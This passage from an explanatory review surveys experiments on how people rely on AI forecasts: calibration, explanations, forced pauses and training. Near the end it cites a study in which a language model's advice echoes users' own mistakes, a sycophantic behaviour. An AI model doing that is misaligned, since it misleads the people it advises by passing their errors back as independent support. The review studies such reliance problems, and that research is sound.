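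The 126 participants in the first experiment received no feedback. Only 29% of those with the underconfident AI recognised that it was underconfident, and only 26% of those with the overconfident AI recognised that it was overconfident. Most thought the AI's confidence was about right. Failing to notice the miscalibration made the AI less useful to them. It raised participants' accuracy by 12 points when its average confidence matched its own accuracy, but by only about 7 points when its confidence was too high or too low.

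Ten photos are too few for anyone to reliably distinguish an AI that is right 70% of the time from one that is right 80% of the time, as its stated confidence implies, even if they see the correct answers. On average, the first gets 7 right and the second gets 8, so it would be unfair to call these participants gullible.

In a second experiment, the researchers told another 126 people whether the AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated, and showed them after each practice photo whether they had been right. Only about three-quarters of those with a miscalibrated AI could then identify the problem, even though they had been told what it was. Their results didn't improve. People with the overconfident AI accepted less of its wrong advice than in the first experiment, but they also rejected more of its correct advice. They had come to distrust its answers as well as its confidence,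 although the answers were as accurate as before.

A sensible response would have been to subtract 10 points from the stated confidence and use the advice as before. The warning may have made this harder, because its example of overconfidence was an AI that states 90% confidence and is right 70% of the time, a gap twice as large as the real one. A warning that gave the actual figures might have worked better.

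### Does better calibration change what people do?

*Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people behave differently once developers have corrected a model's probabilities. In one experiment, 150 people saw 20 rain forecasts each, rated how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity, and then learned whether it had rained. In another, 175 people acted as loan officers and saw a forecast of whether each borrower would repay. The correction reduced the rain model's average calibration error from 8.9 percentage points to 0.8.

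It made no clear difference to how much participants said they trusted the model or how closely their decisions followed its probabilities. The second result is less surprising given how the researchers measured it. They used the correlation between the probabilities and people's decisions, which shows whether people are more inclined to cancel when the chance of rain is higher, but not whether they cancel at the right probability. If a correction turns every 90% into 80% and every 70% into 65%, the days still rank in the same order by chance of rain, so the correlation may barely change even if people make much better choices.

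A further adjustment did change behaviour. According to *prospect theory*, developed by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, people treat small probabilities as larger than they are and large ones as smaller. With the values that Nizri and colleagues used, a stated 90% feels like about 79% and a stated 10% like about 17%. The researchers therefore displayed more extreme numbers to participants. An 80% chance of rain, for instance, appeared as 90% or a little more. In both experiments, decisions followed the displayed probabilities more closely than with the ordinary calibrated model. Stated trust again stayed the same, so the effect would not have shown up in a survey of trust.

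Some of that effect may be an artefact, because spreading the displayed numbers further apart tends to raise a correlation even if people react to each number as before. An earlier study by Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) supports exaggeration more directly. It found that people made more accurate final decisions when an AI adviser appeared more confident than it should have been.

Exaggeration is still risky for a forecasting system that people use for years. A user who keeps records would find that it rains on only 80% of the days when the system stated a 90% chance, and would rightly conclude that the system is overconfident. The photo experiment suggests that such a user might then start to doubt the forecasts themselves. Users who learn to correct for overconfidence, as people did in the dot experiment, would cancel out the exaggeration. Exaggeration may work better for a member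 of the public who checks a forecast once than for a professional who uses it every day.

### Weather decisions with stated uncertainty

Research on weather forecasts is more encouraging about whether people can use probabilities. Joslyn and LeClerc argued in *Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error* (2012) that stating uncertainty improves decisions and reduces the harm from inaccurate forecasts. LeClerc describes an experiment of this kind in detail in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (2014).

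Students played the manager of a road maintenance company on 120 winter nights. Salting the roads cost $1,000. If they didn't salt and the temperature fell to freezing, they paid a $6,000 penalty. Salting is therefore worthwhile when

chance of freezing × $6,000 > $1,000

or whenever the chance is above about 17%. Everyone saw a forecast temperature. Some also saw the chance of freezing, either as a percentage or as a number of days out of 100, while others saw a recommendation from a computer that applied the 17% rule. The table gives results for students who began with the more accurate of two sets of forecasts. The loss is the average amount per night by which their decisions fell short of the best policy.

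| Forecast | Loss per night | Mean trust (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature only | $330 | 2.14 |
| Temperature and recommendation | $293 | 2.21 |
| Temperature and percentage chance | $223 | 2.58 |
| Temperature and days out of 100 | $205 | 2.82 |

Students who saw the probability of freezing were better at telling which nights needed salt. They salted 16% of the time when the chance was just below the 17% threshold and 77% of the time on all nights above it, compared with 26% and 70% for the other students. Stating the uncertainty also protected trust, probably because a freezing night doesn't discredit a forecast that gave it a 20% chance, but it makes a forecast of 35°F with no probability look wrong.

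Few of them had worked out the 17% rule, though. Those who described using a probability threshold put it at about 27% to 31% on average. The group with recommendations could have made the best decision every night by following the computer's advice, but did not do statistically significantly better than students who saw only the temperature. Experience may have discouraged them from following the advice. When the chance of freezing is 20%, salting is right because the expected penalty of $1,200 exceeds the $1,000 cost. But on four out of five such nights the road doesn't freeze, and salting looks like a waste of money.

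### Why real forecasts teach more slowly

The salting task shows that outcomes can mislead people even when they arrive immediately. Outside the laboratory, outcomes usually arrive late. None of these experiments varied the delay, but Li and Steyvers expect learning to be harder when feedback is late or absent. In their model of learning, each adjustment depends on the difference between what the person expected and what happened, so the person has to remember the stated confidence when the outcome arrives. Someone who learns in December that a bill failed may no longer recall whether the forecast in June was 60% or 75%, and knowing the result makes it easy to misremember.

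Delay also means that users have seen fewer outcomes by the time they judge a given forecast. By the fiftieth judgement in the dot experiment, participants had seen 49 outcomes. A user who gets one forecast a day, each of which settles after 30 days, has seen only about 20 by the fiftieth forecast. A user who gets one forecast a month, each of which settles after a year, takes more than four years to reach the fiftieth, and by then the supplier will probably have replaced the model several times.

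Even when outcomes arrive quickly, each one is weak evidence of a system's reliability, because a good probability forecast often looks wrong. Suppose a user wants to know whether a system's 90% forecasts come true 90% of the time or only 75%, and decides to call it overconfident if at least two out of ten forecasts miss. The user would wrongly call an accurate system overconfident 26% of the time and fail to detect an overconfident one 24% of the time. But in the dot experiment, a few outcomes at a stated 60% were enough to expose the overconfident AI, because it was almost always wrong at that level.

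Users never see some outcomes. Participants in the loan experiment learned whether each borrower had repaid, including those they would have rejected, but a real bank doesn't learn whether the applicants it rejects would have repaid. If a risk score overstates the risk of lending to some kinds of applicants and loan officers follow it, they will see no evidence of the mistake, and their trust in the score may even grow.

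Conditions for learning vary greatly between forecasting jobs. A bread planner sees hundreds of outcomes for similar products by the next morning, and could plausibly learn as the participants with the dots did. Someone who uses an agent's forecasts of elections and wars could spend a career without seeing enough outcomes to correct for its confidence. They may also lack a reasonably good answer of their own to compare with the AI's, which gave people in the photo experiment a second way to learn.

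### Trust between systems and from case to case

Users are fairly good at telling a useful system from a poor one when the difference is large and they see the results. Nizri and colleagues showed one group realistic probabilities followed by random outcomes. These participants noticed within 20 forecasts that the system was useless and gave it the lowest trust ratings. They also followed the probabilities less closely than people who saw the same kind of numbers with real outcomes. Nizri and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Yu and colleagues, in which trust grew as people used systems that were at least 70% accurate and fell as they used less accurate ones.

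Trust adjusts more slowly when a system's accuracy changes. In the salting experiment, every student saw one run of relatively accurate forecasts and one run in which the average error was twice as large. Students who saw the accurate run first gave it a mean trust rating of 2.86 out of 5. Those who saw it after the inaccurate run gave it 2.36 and made worse decisions with the same forecasts. Fatigue or shrinking budgets may explain some of the difference, but it fits what Dietvorst and colleagues found about people who have seen an algorithm make mistakes. When an organisation replaces a poor forecasting system with a good one, its staff will probably treat the new one like the old one for a while.

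When users judge whether to trust a particular forecast, they depend heavily on what the system displays. When language models gave only an explanation, people could barely tell the models' right answers from their wrong ones. When a system showed a confidence level or a probability, people's decisions followed it, which helped or hurt them depending on whether it was informative or misleading. People with knowledge of their own, like the planner who has heard about a street festival, can do better. Everyone else's trust in a particular forecast can be only about as well calibrated as the number shown with it. If many outcomes arrive quickly, users can eventually learn to correct a bad number themselves. If outcomes are slow, someone has to check the stated probabilities against past outcomes before users see them.

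## Do explanations and forced pauses improve reliance?

The confidence figure beside a forecast shows how sure the system is, but not why. In several large experiments, explaining how the system reached its forecast either made people follow it more, whether it was right or wrong, or had no clear effect. Many researchers had hoped that explanations would help people spot bad forecasts before the outcomes were known. Explanations have worked better when they make a mistake quick to see. Making people think before they see the system's advice also reduces over-reliance, but it takes time and can make them lose some of the benefit of good advice.

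### Kinds of explanation

Suppose software forecasts that a shop will sell 140 loaves on Saturday. The table shows four kinds of explanation it might display.

| Kind of explanation | What the planner might see |
|---|---|
| Inputs that mattered | Hot weather adds 12 loaves and payday adds 8 to the usual 120 |
| Similar past cases | The shop sold between 131 and 149 loaves on the last four hot Saturdays after payday |
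| Written argument | A paragraph arguing that people buy more bread for barbecues when they have just been paid |
| Sources | Links to the weather forecast and the sales records |

Forecasting agents usually give a written argument with sources. If the method is simple enough, developers can also show all of it, for example as a formula that turns the inputs into a forecast.

People say they want explanations. In *The Risk of Algorithm Transparency* (Haubitz, Lehmann and colleagues, 2021), 95% of 450 operations management students said they would want to know how an algorithm that advised them worked. The experts whom Faas and colleagues asked to review an AI's grading also wanted to understand how it reached its decisions.

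### Why explanations seemed to work

In early experiments, people who received AI advice with explanations did better than people working alone. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) looked at eight such studies and found that in each of them the AI alone did better than people using its advice. In one, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with the AI, but the AI alone was right 87% of the time. When an AI is that much more accurate than its users, anything that makes them follow it more, including blind trust, will raise their scores.

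Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 people to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer logic questions from a law school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions. Everyone who had the AI's help saw its answer and its confidence. Some also saw an explanation, which was highlighted words or phrases for the reviews and a short argument written by a person for the logic questions.

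People working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone on all three tasks, but explanations did not reliably improve their results further. On the beer reviews, people were right 89% of the time when they saw only the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when they also saw the words that had most influenced the answer. For beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

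This can leave the total unchanged. Suppose a person and an AI disagree on 100 yes/no forecasts, each is right on 50 of them, and the person switches to the AI's answer half the time. If explanations raise the switching rate to 70%, whether or not the AI is right, the person gains 10 right answers and loses 10. If the AI were right on 80 of the 100, the same change would gain 16 and lose 4. The explanations would then seem to work because they reduced reliance loss, but they would not have helped the person tell good advice from bad.

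The book reviews were a partial exception. Explaining the AI's answer improved people's accuracy by 5% on the reviews it got wrong. Most people could recognise these mistakes without help, and they learned after each review whether they had been right. Bansal and colleagues suggest that seeing obvious mistakes made people wary.

The researchers also tried a design in which the AI gave the case for a second answer whenever its confidence was low. People agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their final answers were no more accurate. On the beer reviews, 70% of people who saw a version of this design with explanations selected by a person still found the AI useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence. A company that judged the explanations only by surveying its users would therefore consider them a success, despite the lack of improvement in accuracy.

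### Showing people the whole model

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested the effect of showing people a model's full formula. In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of flats, most of them with help from a statistical model. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each flat. Some people also saw the model's forecast and the formula behind it, while others saw the forecast without the formula. The simpler of the model's two versions used only the number of bathrooms and the floor area, adding $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot.

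People who saw the simple formula understood it well enough to guess the model's forecasts better than everyone else. But they followed the model's forecasts no more closely than people who had a more complicated model and no formula. On ordinary flats both groups would have been more accurate if they had just accepted the forecasts.

The researchers also included flats that the model overpriced. One had a single bedroom and three bathrooms, and the two extra bathrooms added $700,000 to the forecast. People who saw the formula corrected this forecast less than people who did not. The same happened when the researchers repeated the experiment with typical US prices. That flat was invented, so it had no true price, but both experiments also included a real flat with one bedroom and two bathrooms. People who saw a formula made larger errors in pricing it than people who saw only the forecast,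 and people with no model made the smallest errors.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that reading the model's formula distracts people from what is unusual about a flat. In their last experiment, some participants saw a red warning that a flat had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The warning led people to correct the forecast more, and when it was shown, seeing the formula made no clear difference. Seeing the formula also did no clear harm in an experiment where people estimated every price before being introduced to the model.

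The warning is more practical for a busy planner because it takes a second to read. However, the researchers knew which flats were unusual because they had chosen them. An organisation would need software to detect unusual inputs, and that software would miss some, including any case made unusual by something missing from the data, such as a street festival.

### When checking is cheap

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) offer a more hopeful account of these failures in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. They argue that people weigh, not necessarily consciously, the effort of checking an answer against the benefit of getting it right. An explanation should reduce over-reliance only if it makes checking much easier than doing the task. Reading the highlighted words in a short review takes about as much effort as reading the review, so on this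 account those explanations could do little to reduce over-reliance.

Suppose an AI is right with probability *p*, and a careful check always finds the right answer. Checking is then worthwhile if

effort of checking < (1 − *p*) × value of a right answer

Suppose a person has to find which of four exits leads out of a maze. A right answer earns 50 cents, and the AI is right 80% of the time. Following the AI earns 40 cents on average and checking its answer earns 50, so checking is worth up to 10 cents of effort. The effort figures in the table are invented.

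| Maze and explanation | How to check | Effort (cents) | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, none | Solve the maze | 3 | Check |
| Small, AI's path drawn on the maze | Look along the path | 2 | Check |
| Large, none | Solve the maze | 25 | Follow the AI |
| Large, AI's path in words | Trace "left, up, right …" | 20 | Follow the AI |
| Large, AI's path drawn on the maze | Look along the path | 4 | Check |

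The explanation changes the better choice only in the last row. Vasconcelos and colleagues found much the same pattern in five studies in which 731 people solved mazes with an AI's help. When the AI chose a wrong exit, its path went through a wall. Drawing the path reduced over-reliance in the largest mazes but made no clear difference in small and medium ones. Describing the path in words was no better than giving no explanation. In one version, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this version followed a wrong answer.

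On the large mazes, people also followed fewer wrong answers when a right one earned 50 cents instead of 1 cent. They do not calculate the payoff exactly, though. By the formula, checking is worth only a fifth of a cent when a right answer earns 1 cent, and most of the studies paid a flat fee with no bonus. Participants must also have wanted to be right for its own sake, and some said they enjoyed the mazes.

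By the same formula, checking is worth less as the AI becomes more accurate. If the AI is right 98% of the time, checking a 50-cent answer is worth only 1 cent, which doesn't justify the effort of checking even a drawn path. People may therefore stop reading an explanation that helped them oversee a less accurate system, unless it becomes easier to check or developers show it only for more important forecasts.

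### Explanations that people can check

A drawn path is an unusually good explanation because it is a complete proof and anyone can see whether it crosses a wall. A planner can't tell just by looking that 12 extra loaves is the wrong allowance for hot weather. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that their explanations were ideal and that their results may not carry over to uncertain tasks or partial explanations.

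Planners can check a forecast's assumptions more easily than its calculation. If the software displayed "27°C, ordinary Saturday, no local events" beside its forecast of 140 loaves, a planner who had heard about the street festival would see within seconds that the forecast had left it out. The list wouldn't help a planner who hadn't heard about the festival. None of these experiments tested such a list, but it fits the cost-benefit account better than a breakdown of the calculation does.

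Gor and colleagues' trivia tournament offers some evidence that explanations help when people can check them on the spot. Players gave up a wrong answer 12% more often when the AI's explanation cited specific clues from the question. One team had the same wrong answer as an AI that was 95% confident. The team switched to a second AI's correct answer, given with only 80% confidence, because that AI had cited the question.

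The players generally judged explanations by features that were poor indicators of whether the AI was right. Gor and colleagues measured 57 features of each explanation. A language model's rating of how well the explanation showed an understanding of the question was enough on its own to predict whether the AI was right in 76% of cases. The players' choices depended more on surface features, such as whether the explanation contained quotations. Only one feature, grounding in evidence, was among the best predictors of both the AI's accuracy and the players' choices.

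This evidence is observational, so the AI systems may have cited more clues on easier questions. When revising an answer, players cited an AI system's explanation as their reason in only 4.4% of decisions, compared with 54.8% for agreement between AI systems.

In a trivia game, the clue is already on the screen, but a reader of a forecasting agent's report has to open a source and find the passage, which takes much more work. Developers could reduce that work by quoting the relevant sentence next to each claim. The reader could then see quickly whether a source supports the claim, though not whether the agent overlooked a better source.

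### Telling people about a system's limits

Developers can tell people in advance where a system fails instead of explaining each forecast. Ventura and colleagues tested this with their melanoma scores. Participants received one of five introductions before judging 15 cases. One had no examples, while others showed the AI making confident predictions, unconfident ones or both. The fullest introduction also showed that rotating, blurring or brightening a picture could greatly change the score for the same patch of skin.

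The introduction about limits did not clearly change participants' overall trust in the system once the researchers adjusted for differences between the groups. It did shift their ratings of individual cases compared with the introduction that had no examples, but whether those ratings became better calibrated depended on which measure of accuracy the researchers compared them with. Participants' calibration also did not improve as they worked through the cases.

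That last result is not surprising, because only the researchers knew which predictions were right. The warning that the AI could be fragile was also general and did not identify which of the 15 scores to doubt, whereas the red warning about bathrooms appeared beside the flats it applied to. The study measured ratings rather than decisions, so people might still have acted differently after the introduction about limits.

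### When the method looks too simple

Most of the experiments so far concern people who follow bad advice, but explaining a method can also make people reject good advice. Researchers in Cologne built a tool to help an equipment manufacturer stock spare parts. The company wanted planners to see how the tool worked, expecting them to follow it more. The researchers then gave students a similar stocking problem and advice that was always the best possible. Students who received an explanation of the simple rule behind the advice followed the advice less often than students who did not.

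Lehmann, Haubitz and colleagues found the same thing with forecasts in *Keep It Mystic?*, where they explained a simple but optimal forecasting algorithm to some participants. Those participants understood the algorithm better than the others did, but they valued its advice less, used it less and forecast less accurately.

In a later experiment, Haubitz and colleagues compared simple and complex methods. Participants saw ten periods of sales for each of ten products, forecast the next period, and could revise their forecast after seeing an algorithm's. The algorithm's forecasts were the same for everyone. Compared with participants who knew nothing about the method, those who learned that it was simple gave its forecasts less weight, and those who learned that it was complex gave them more.

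*The risk of algorithm transparency* (Lehmann, Haubitz and colleagues, 2022), the published version of this research, states the result more cautiously. People who think the method is too simple for the job use its advice much less, while thinking it too complex has no significant effect.

This is a poor way to judge a forecast. The sales in the experiment varied randomly around a steady level, and for such data a plain average of past sales is hard to beat. Many useful formulas are simple, including the count of 21 factors that Burgess used to predict parole outcomes. A preference for impressive methods could also lead people to accept a bad forecast from a complicated model.

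An organisation could respond by showing staff the simple method together with its record, for example by telling planners that the average has had smaller errors than their own forecasts over the past year. This would be more honest than hiding the method, which might leave staff feeling deceived if they found out later. These experiments did not test showing the method and its record together.

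### Deciding first, waiting or asking

If people don't engage with explanations, designers can try to make them. Doctors use *cognitive forcing functions*, such as checklists and pauses before a diagnosis, to interrupt quick judgments at the moment of decision. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos applied this idea to AI advice in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). They showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a lower-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals.

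Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others were given one of three forcing designs, in which they either made a choice before seeing the suggestion and could then revise it, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or clicked a button to see it. The table gives the results for identifying the ingredient. The last column combines the three forcing designs, which did not differ significantly.

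| | No AI | AI shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right, meals where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing people to think reduced over-reliance by a quarter, but on meals where the AI was wrong, they still did much worse than people who had no AI. Accuracy over all meals barely changed. The averages imply that when the AI was right, accuracy fell from about 72% to about 67%, which cancelled most of the gain. This estimate is rough, but it suggests forcing may have made people warier of the AI in general as well as better at catching its mistakes.

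On those figures, forcing raises accuracy by 19 percentage points when the AI is wrong and lowers it by 5 when the AI is right, so it improves overall accuracy only if the AI is wrong in more than about 21% of cases. If people reacted the same way to an AI that was wrong in 5% of cases, forcing would lead to about four fewer right answers in every 100, so a forced pause on every forecast from a good system would do harm. On unusual days, when the same system might be wrong half the time, forcing would add about seven right answers in every 100.

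Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex, at 2.95 out of 5 compared with 2.64. They also trusted and preferred them slightly less, but those differences could be due to chance. Participants who gave higher trust and preference ratings tended to perform worse on the meals where the AI was wrong. An organisation that chose its software by staff preference might therefore pick the version that leaves staff most exposed to the AI's errors.

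Buçinca and colleagues also checked whether everyone benefited equally. They divided participants by *need for cognition*, a measure of how much a person enjoys demanding thought. The table shows how often each group was right when the AI was wrong. The full task also required participants to find the best replacement for the ingredient.

| Need for cognition | Right ingredient, AI shown immediately → forcing | Full task right, AI shown immediately → forcing |
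|---|---|---|
| High | 8% → 29% | 2% → 11% |
| Low | 9% → 26% | 3% → 6% |

Both groups became much better at finding the ingredient, but on the full task only people who enjoy thinking showed a clear improvement. The evidence that one group benefited more is therefore fairly weak. It comes from the harder part of the task, where being willing to think again was not enough.

### Matching the design to the error

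No single design works everywhere. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 papers on appropriate reliance and found that measures such as explanations helped in 7, did harm in 5 and had no explicit effect in 6. An organisation can use these results more easily if it first identifies the mistake its staff are making.

| What goes wrong | Design that may help | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| People follow a bad forecast because checking takes too long | An explanation that makes the mistake visible, such as a list of assumptions or quoted evidence | A few seconds per forecast |
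| People overlook an unusual case | A warning beside that case | Software to detect such cases, plus false alarms |
| People accept forecasts without thinking | Deciding first or a forced pause, where the system is often wrong | 30 seconds or more per forecast, and some good advice lost |
| People reject a good forecast because the method seems too simple | The method shown with its record (untested) | Keeping a record of past errors |

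The slower measures take too long to use on every forecast. A 30-second pause on each of 200 forecasts would take 100 minutes a day, but only five minutes if it applied to the ten most unusual. Deciding first takes longer per forecast because the planner has to make a forecast by hand. At two minutes each, a planner could make 15 in half an hour. Those 15 would also keep the planner in practice, which was Bainbridge's concern, and give the company a record of how accurate the planner is without the software.

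Transparency may be more useful to the people who test a system than to those who use it every day. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues could invent flats that their model would overprice because they could see from its formula how much each bathroom added to the price. An organisation could look for such weaknesses before planners see any forecasts, and use them to decide which cases get a warning.

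## Can training prepare people to use and oversee forecasts?

A planner who sees a warning beside an unusual forecast still has to judge whether the forecast is wrong. Training could help by teaching people about probability, the limits of their own judgment, or the kinds of mistakes a system makes. It could also preserve their ability to forecast alone when the system fails. The evidence is strongest for training in probability. In randomised trials, less than an hour of instruction made people's own forecasts more accurate. Training about AI has had mixed results and sometimes makes people reject good advice. Researchers have done little to test ways of preserving skill among people who use AI.

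### An hour of probability training

*Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports on four forecasting tournaments that the US intelligence services sponsored between 2011 and 2015. Each lasted about nine months and had 100 to 150 questions, such as whether Russia would test an intercontinental missile by a given date. The researchers randomly assigned volunteers to training or no training. The training taught people to start from how often similar events had happened, average independent estimates, update their forecasts in proportion to new evidence, and watch for common biases.

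Trained forecasters had better Brier scores by 10% in the first year, 12% in the second, 6% in the third and 7% in the fourth. A 10% improvement would reduce a score of 0.20 to 0.18. Trained forecasters were ahead at both the start and the end of each tournament, so the gain lasted about nine months. Returning forecasters stayed in the same group, so the results don't show whether one session helps for longer than that. In an earlier paper on the first two years, Mellers et al. found that training improved both calibration and resolution, the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones.

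Experience alone helped less than training. People who had taken part in an earlier year were not significantly more accurate than newcomers. In the fourth year, trained forecasters could mark which principle they had used for each forecast. Forecasts based on similar past events were more accurate than the rest, though this may only be because better forecasters used that principle more often.

Most of the participants were highly educated, and the analysis included only those who attempted more than 30 questions. Participants also had no AI system to consult, and training would probably improve accuracy less for people who have one. In the earlier example, the AI is typically off by 20 loaves and the planner by 30, and their errors have a correlation of 0.3. If training reduced the planner's error variance by 10% and left the correlation unchanged, the error variance of the best joint forecast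 would fall by less than 3%. Training might also help a reviewer notice when an AI forecast doesn't account for how often similar events happen, but the tournaments did not test this.

### Teaching people their own limits

People who overrate themselves are likely to take too little advice. In *Knowing About Knowing*, 249 people answered two sets of six logic questions. For each question, they gave an answer, saw an AI's answer and then made a final choice. The AI was right on four of the six questions in each set. After each set, participants estimated how many they had got right. The table shows the results for the first set.

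| Estimate of own score | Final answers right | Switched when they disagreed with the AI | Correct switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too low | 72% | 50% | 65% |
| Accurate | 61% | 53% | 58% |
| Too high | 45% | 32% | 27% |

People who overrated themselves would have done much better by always following the AI, which was right 67% of the time. But the researchers used the same six questions to sort people and to measure their performance. Someone who expected four right answers and got three through bad luck would count as overrating themselves and would also have a low score. Rejecting good advice could also put someone in that group by lowering their score. The table therefore exaggerates how much overconfidence reduces reliance.

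About half of the participants then took a tutorial with four practice questions. After each question, they saw the right answer and, if they had missed it, an explanation of their mistake. Among the 87 people who took the tutorial after misjudging their first score, the average misjudgment fell from 1.67 questions to 1.14. Accuracy rose from 46% to 51% among those who had overrated themselves, but fell from 73% to 55% among those who had underrated themselves. The researchers suggest that the tutorial may have made the second group overconfident, or made them less willing to rely on the AI by showing its mistakes.

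Luck could explain much of this. People who underrated themselves on the first set had often scored unusually well, so their scores would tend to fall on the second set even without a tutorial. Likewise, the scores of people who overrated themselves would tend to rise. A fairer test is to compare everyone who took the tutorial with everyone who answered the same practice questions without feedback. The two groups did not differ significantly in accuracy or reliance on the second set.

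Knowing about AI doesn't seem to solve the problem either. Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* describes a study in which people of all skill levels overestimated their performance when using ChatGPT, and those who knew more about AI overestimated it more.

### Teaching where a system fails

*To Err Is AI!* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju, 2024) reports an experiment that tried to teach people about an AI's mistakes by having them debug it. The 234 participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, in two sets of ten. The AI was right on eight in each set. Between the sets, about three-quarters of participants examined eight more reviews in which the AI had highlighted the words behind its answer. They corrected the highlights, said whether the answer was right, and immediately saw what they had missed. The control group judged the same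 eight reviews without feedback.

Among people who did the exercise, accuracy fell from 67% to 63%, correct switching from 38% to 30%, and correct holding from 64% to 61%. The researchers had expected the exercise to help people tell good advice from bad. Both before and after it, participants thought the AI was right on about six reviews out of ten, when it was right on eight.

The exercise may have given people the wrong impression of the AI's accuracy, because the AI was wrong on half of the practice reviews but only a fifth of the others. Some of the feedback was also too detailed to be useful, such as a correction to how strongly the word "the" suggested a fake review. Fatigue may also explain the result, because the study took 51 minutes on average. Changes in reliance were not clearly different between people who did the exercise and the control group.

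Telling people when a system is likely to fail looks more promising. According to *Knowing About Knowing*, Chiang and Yin found that a brief lesson on how a model can do worse on unfamiliar kinds of data reduced over-reliance on the model when it faced such data. For example, a planner who learns that the software has no data on street festivals would know to doubt its forecasts for festival days.

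General warnings give no such guidance and can make people perform worse. TRR 318's *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI?* describes experiments by Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau in which an AI's advice on classifying images got worse during the task. Urging people to be sceptical did not improve their performance and tended to make it worse.

### Courses for people who use language models

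*AI literacy* courses teach people how AI works, where it fails and how to question it. *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025) tested a brief lesson of this kind on 36 Estonian school students. A randomly chosen half spent about four minutes reading about how ChatGPT works, its limits and how to use it, while the others read only a general introduction. All the students then tried eight maths puzzles with advice from ChatGPT, which was wrong on four of them.

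| | Text on ChatGPT's limits | General introduction |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted wrong advice | 49% | 56% |
| Rejected correct advice | 37% | 19% |

Only the increase in rejected correct advice was statistically significant. The results are compatible with anything from a fall in over-reliance of about 27 percentage points to a rise of about 13, so the study was too small to rule out a useful reduction. The design may also have exaggerated under-reliance, because the researchers removed ChatGPT's answer from the options when students chose to solve a puzzle themselves. A student who only wanted to check correct advice could not then accept it.

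Longer training with practice had better results in a French school. Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, studied 116 students aged about 13 to 15. Some attended a two-hour workshop where they practised judging whether a prompt suited its purpose and whether the answer was good enough. Two days later, all the students solved science problems with a chatbot, using suggested prompts or their own. Half of the suggested prompts left out important information.

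Students who had attended the workshop accepted 52% of these poor prompts, compared with 67% for students who had not. When they accepted one, they asked a follow-up question 59% of the time, compared with 28% for the other students. Their final scores were modestly higher. However, the researchers assigned whole classes according to the timetable, so differences between classes may explain some of the gains. They also excluded 27 students who attended the workshop but missed the test.

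Bad advice can still mislead people after a long course. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports on 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course. Those who received error-free advice scored 85% for diagnostic reasoning, while those who received advice with errors in three of the six cases scored 73%. The adjusted difference was 14 points. If the errors had no effect on the other three cases, the difference on the three cases with flawed advice was about 28 points. All the doctors had taken the course, so the trial cannot show whether they would have done worse without it. Akhtar et al. (2025), in *Diagnostic Reasoning With and Without AI Support*, registered another trial in which all the doctors had training. It compares doctors with and without ChatGPT, so it tests access to the tool rather than the training.

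Doctors may also need to learn when to accept an AI's advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes a trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 doctors diagnosed difficult cases. The median score was 76% for doctors with GPT-4 and 74% for those without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Goh and colleagues suggest that the doctors wrote poor prompts or dismissed correct suggestions, but they did not test either explanation. If doctors did dismiss correct suggestions, a course that dwells on AI's mistakes could lead them to dismiss more.

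### Practising without the system

None of these courses maintains the skill a person needs when the system fails. Bainbridge suggested that plant operators take manual control briefly in every shift, or practise on a simulator. She also warned that a simulator can't prepare people for unforeseen faults.

A planner can practise by making a forecast before seeing the software's. Researchers have tested this order with people who use AI, but have mainly measured its immediate effect on their decisions. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a 2025 randomised trial with 70 clinicians, those who made their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's scored 82%, while those who saw the AI's first scored 85%. The difference could be due to chance, and both groups did better than clinicians with only their usual resources, who scored 75%. Judging first seems to make little difference to accuracy, but a trial this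 short cannot show whether it preserves skill.

Planners should also get the AI's forecast before telling it their own. Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, found that people's mistakes carried over into a language model's advice, which made both the advice and the people's final answers worse. Training in AI literacy and prompting reduced direct copying of people's wrong rankings but did not stop their mistakes from carrying over. A planner who tells a chatbot that they expect to sell 100 loaves may get back a forecast close to 100 and mistake it for independent support.

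Pilots routinely practise emergencies in flight simulators. A company could run a similar drill by having planners work without the software for a morning or by planting errors in the forecasts. The debugging exercise, which is the closest of these studies to a test on people who use AI, shows a possible danger. A drill has to contain more failures than ordinary work, so the organisers should tell people how often the system really fails.

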